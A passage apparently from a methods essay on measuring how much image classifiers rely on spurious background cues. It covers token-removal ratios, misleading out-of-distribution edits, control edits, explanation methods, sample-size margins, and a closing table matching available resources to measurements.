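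These ratios do not measure how much the output depends on the surroundings. If removing the most influential token outside the box lowers the probability by 0.02, and removing the most influential one inside lowers it by 0.01, the ratio is 2. If the drops are 0.20 and 0.40, the ratio is 0.5, although the background token has ten times the effect. A high ratio can also occur without bias. The classes with the highest ratios included ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars, which are often so small that it makes sense to use the surroundings as evidence.

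Removing one token at a time also misses cues that span several tokens. In the network trained with labels, removing the most influential token lowered the probability by 0.06 on average, and removing the top twenty lowered it by 0.20. To measure reliance on a particular cue, one could remove all of its tokens together and, as a control, separately remove the same number from elsewhere in the image.

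Kang and colleagues also compared their ratios with a measure that adds noise inside or outside the object. In 59.5 to 79.5% of cases, depending on the network and the ratio, the two measures agreed on whether a picture's ratio was above 1. They acknowledge that they have not validated their scores against known spurious cues.

### When an edit cannot give the answer

An edited image may be so unlike the training images that the model's output mainly reflects how unusual the edit is. Kang and colleagues give examples in which ResNet-50 classified a photograph correctly but misclassified it after they blacked out some patches. In one, it labelled a brambling, a small bird, as a crossword puzzle. A user who attributed the error to the missing parts of the bird would have misread the result. One way to address this is to train the network further on images with missing patches, as in the benchmark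 by Hesse and colleagues, but this changes the network being tested. Alternatives that avoid this are to use a control edit, try a second kind of edit or remove tokens.

Some cues cannot be changed alone. Tokas and colleagues point out that their method has no region to cover for lighting, though one could brighten or darken the whole picture. Two concepts may also exclude each other, so adding one means removing the other. People may not know which features of a chest X-ray to alter to change the patient's apparent sex, and only a generative model could attempt the edit. If two edits of the same cue give very different results, it is more honest to report the range between them than either value alone.

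Finally, image edits can only test cues that someone has thought of, but explanations can suggest others. A heatmap may draw attention to a watermark, and *UNBOX* (2026) describes in words what a classifier responds to, using only its output probabilities. For the class daisy, the descriptions pointed to the vegetation in the background rather than the shape of the flower. Such a description is a hypothesis, and replacing the vegetation while keeping the flower would show how much the classifier's decision depends on the vegetation.

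If the pictures can't be edited, labelling a modest number of them for the suspected cue still allows a rough estimate of the accuracy gap between pictures with and without it. With 100 pictures in each group and accuracy of about 80%, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly 11 points, and with 400 in each group it is about 5.5. The table shows which measurement to use and how explanations can help.

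| What the user has | How to measure the degree of bias | How to use explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the class and the cue | Accuracy for each combination of class and cue, with the gap and the worst-group accuracy | To look for causes of a gap |
| A way to edit the cue | Flip rate or average change in probability, minus the result of a control edit | To choose which region or property to edit |
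| Both | The accuracy gap for errors, and the flip rate for reliance on the cue | To look for further cues |
| Neither | No measurement yet; first label some pictures or develop an edit | To propose cues to label or edit |
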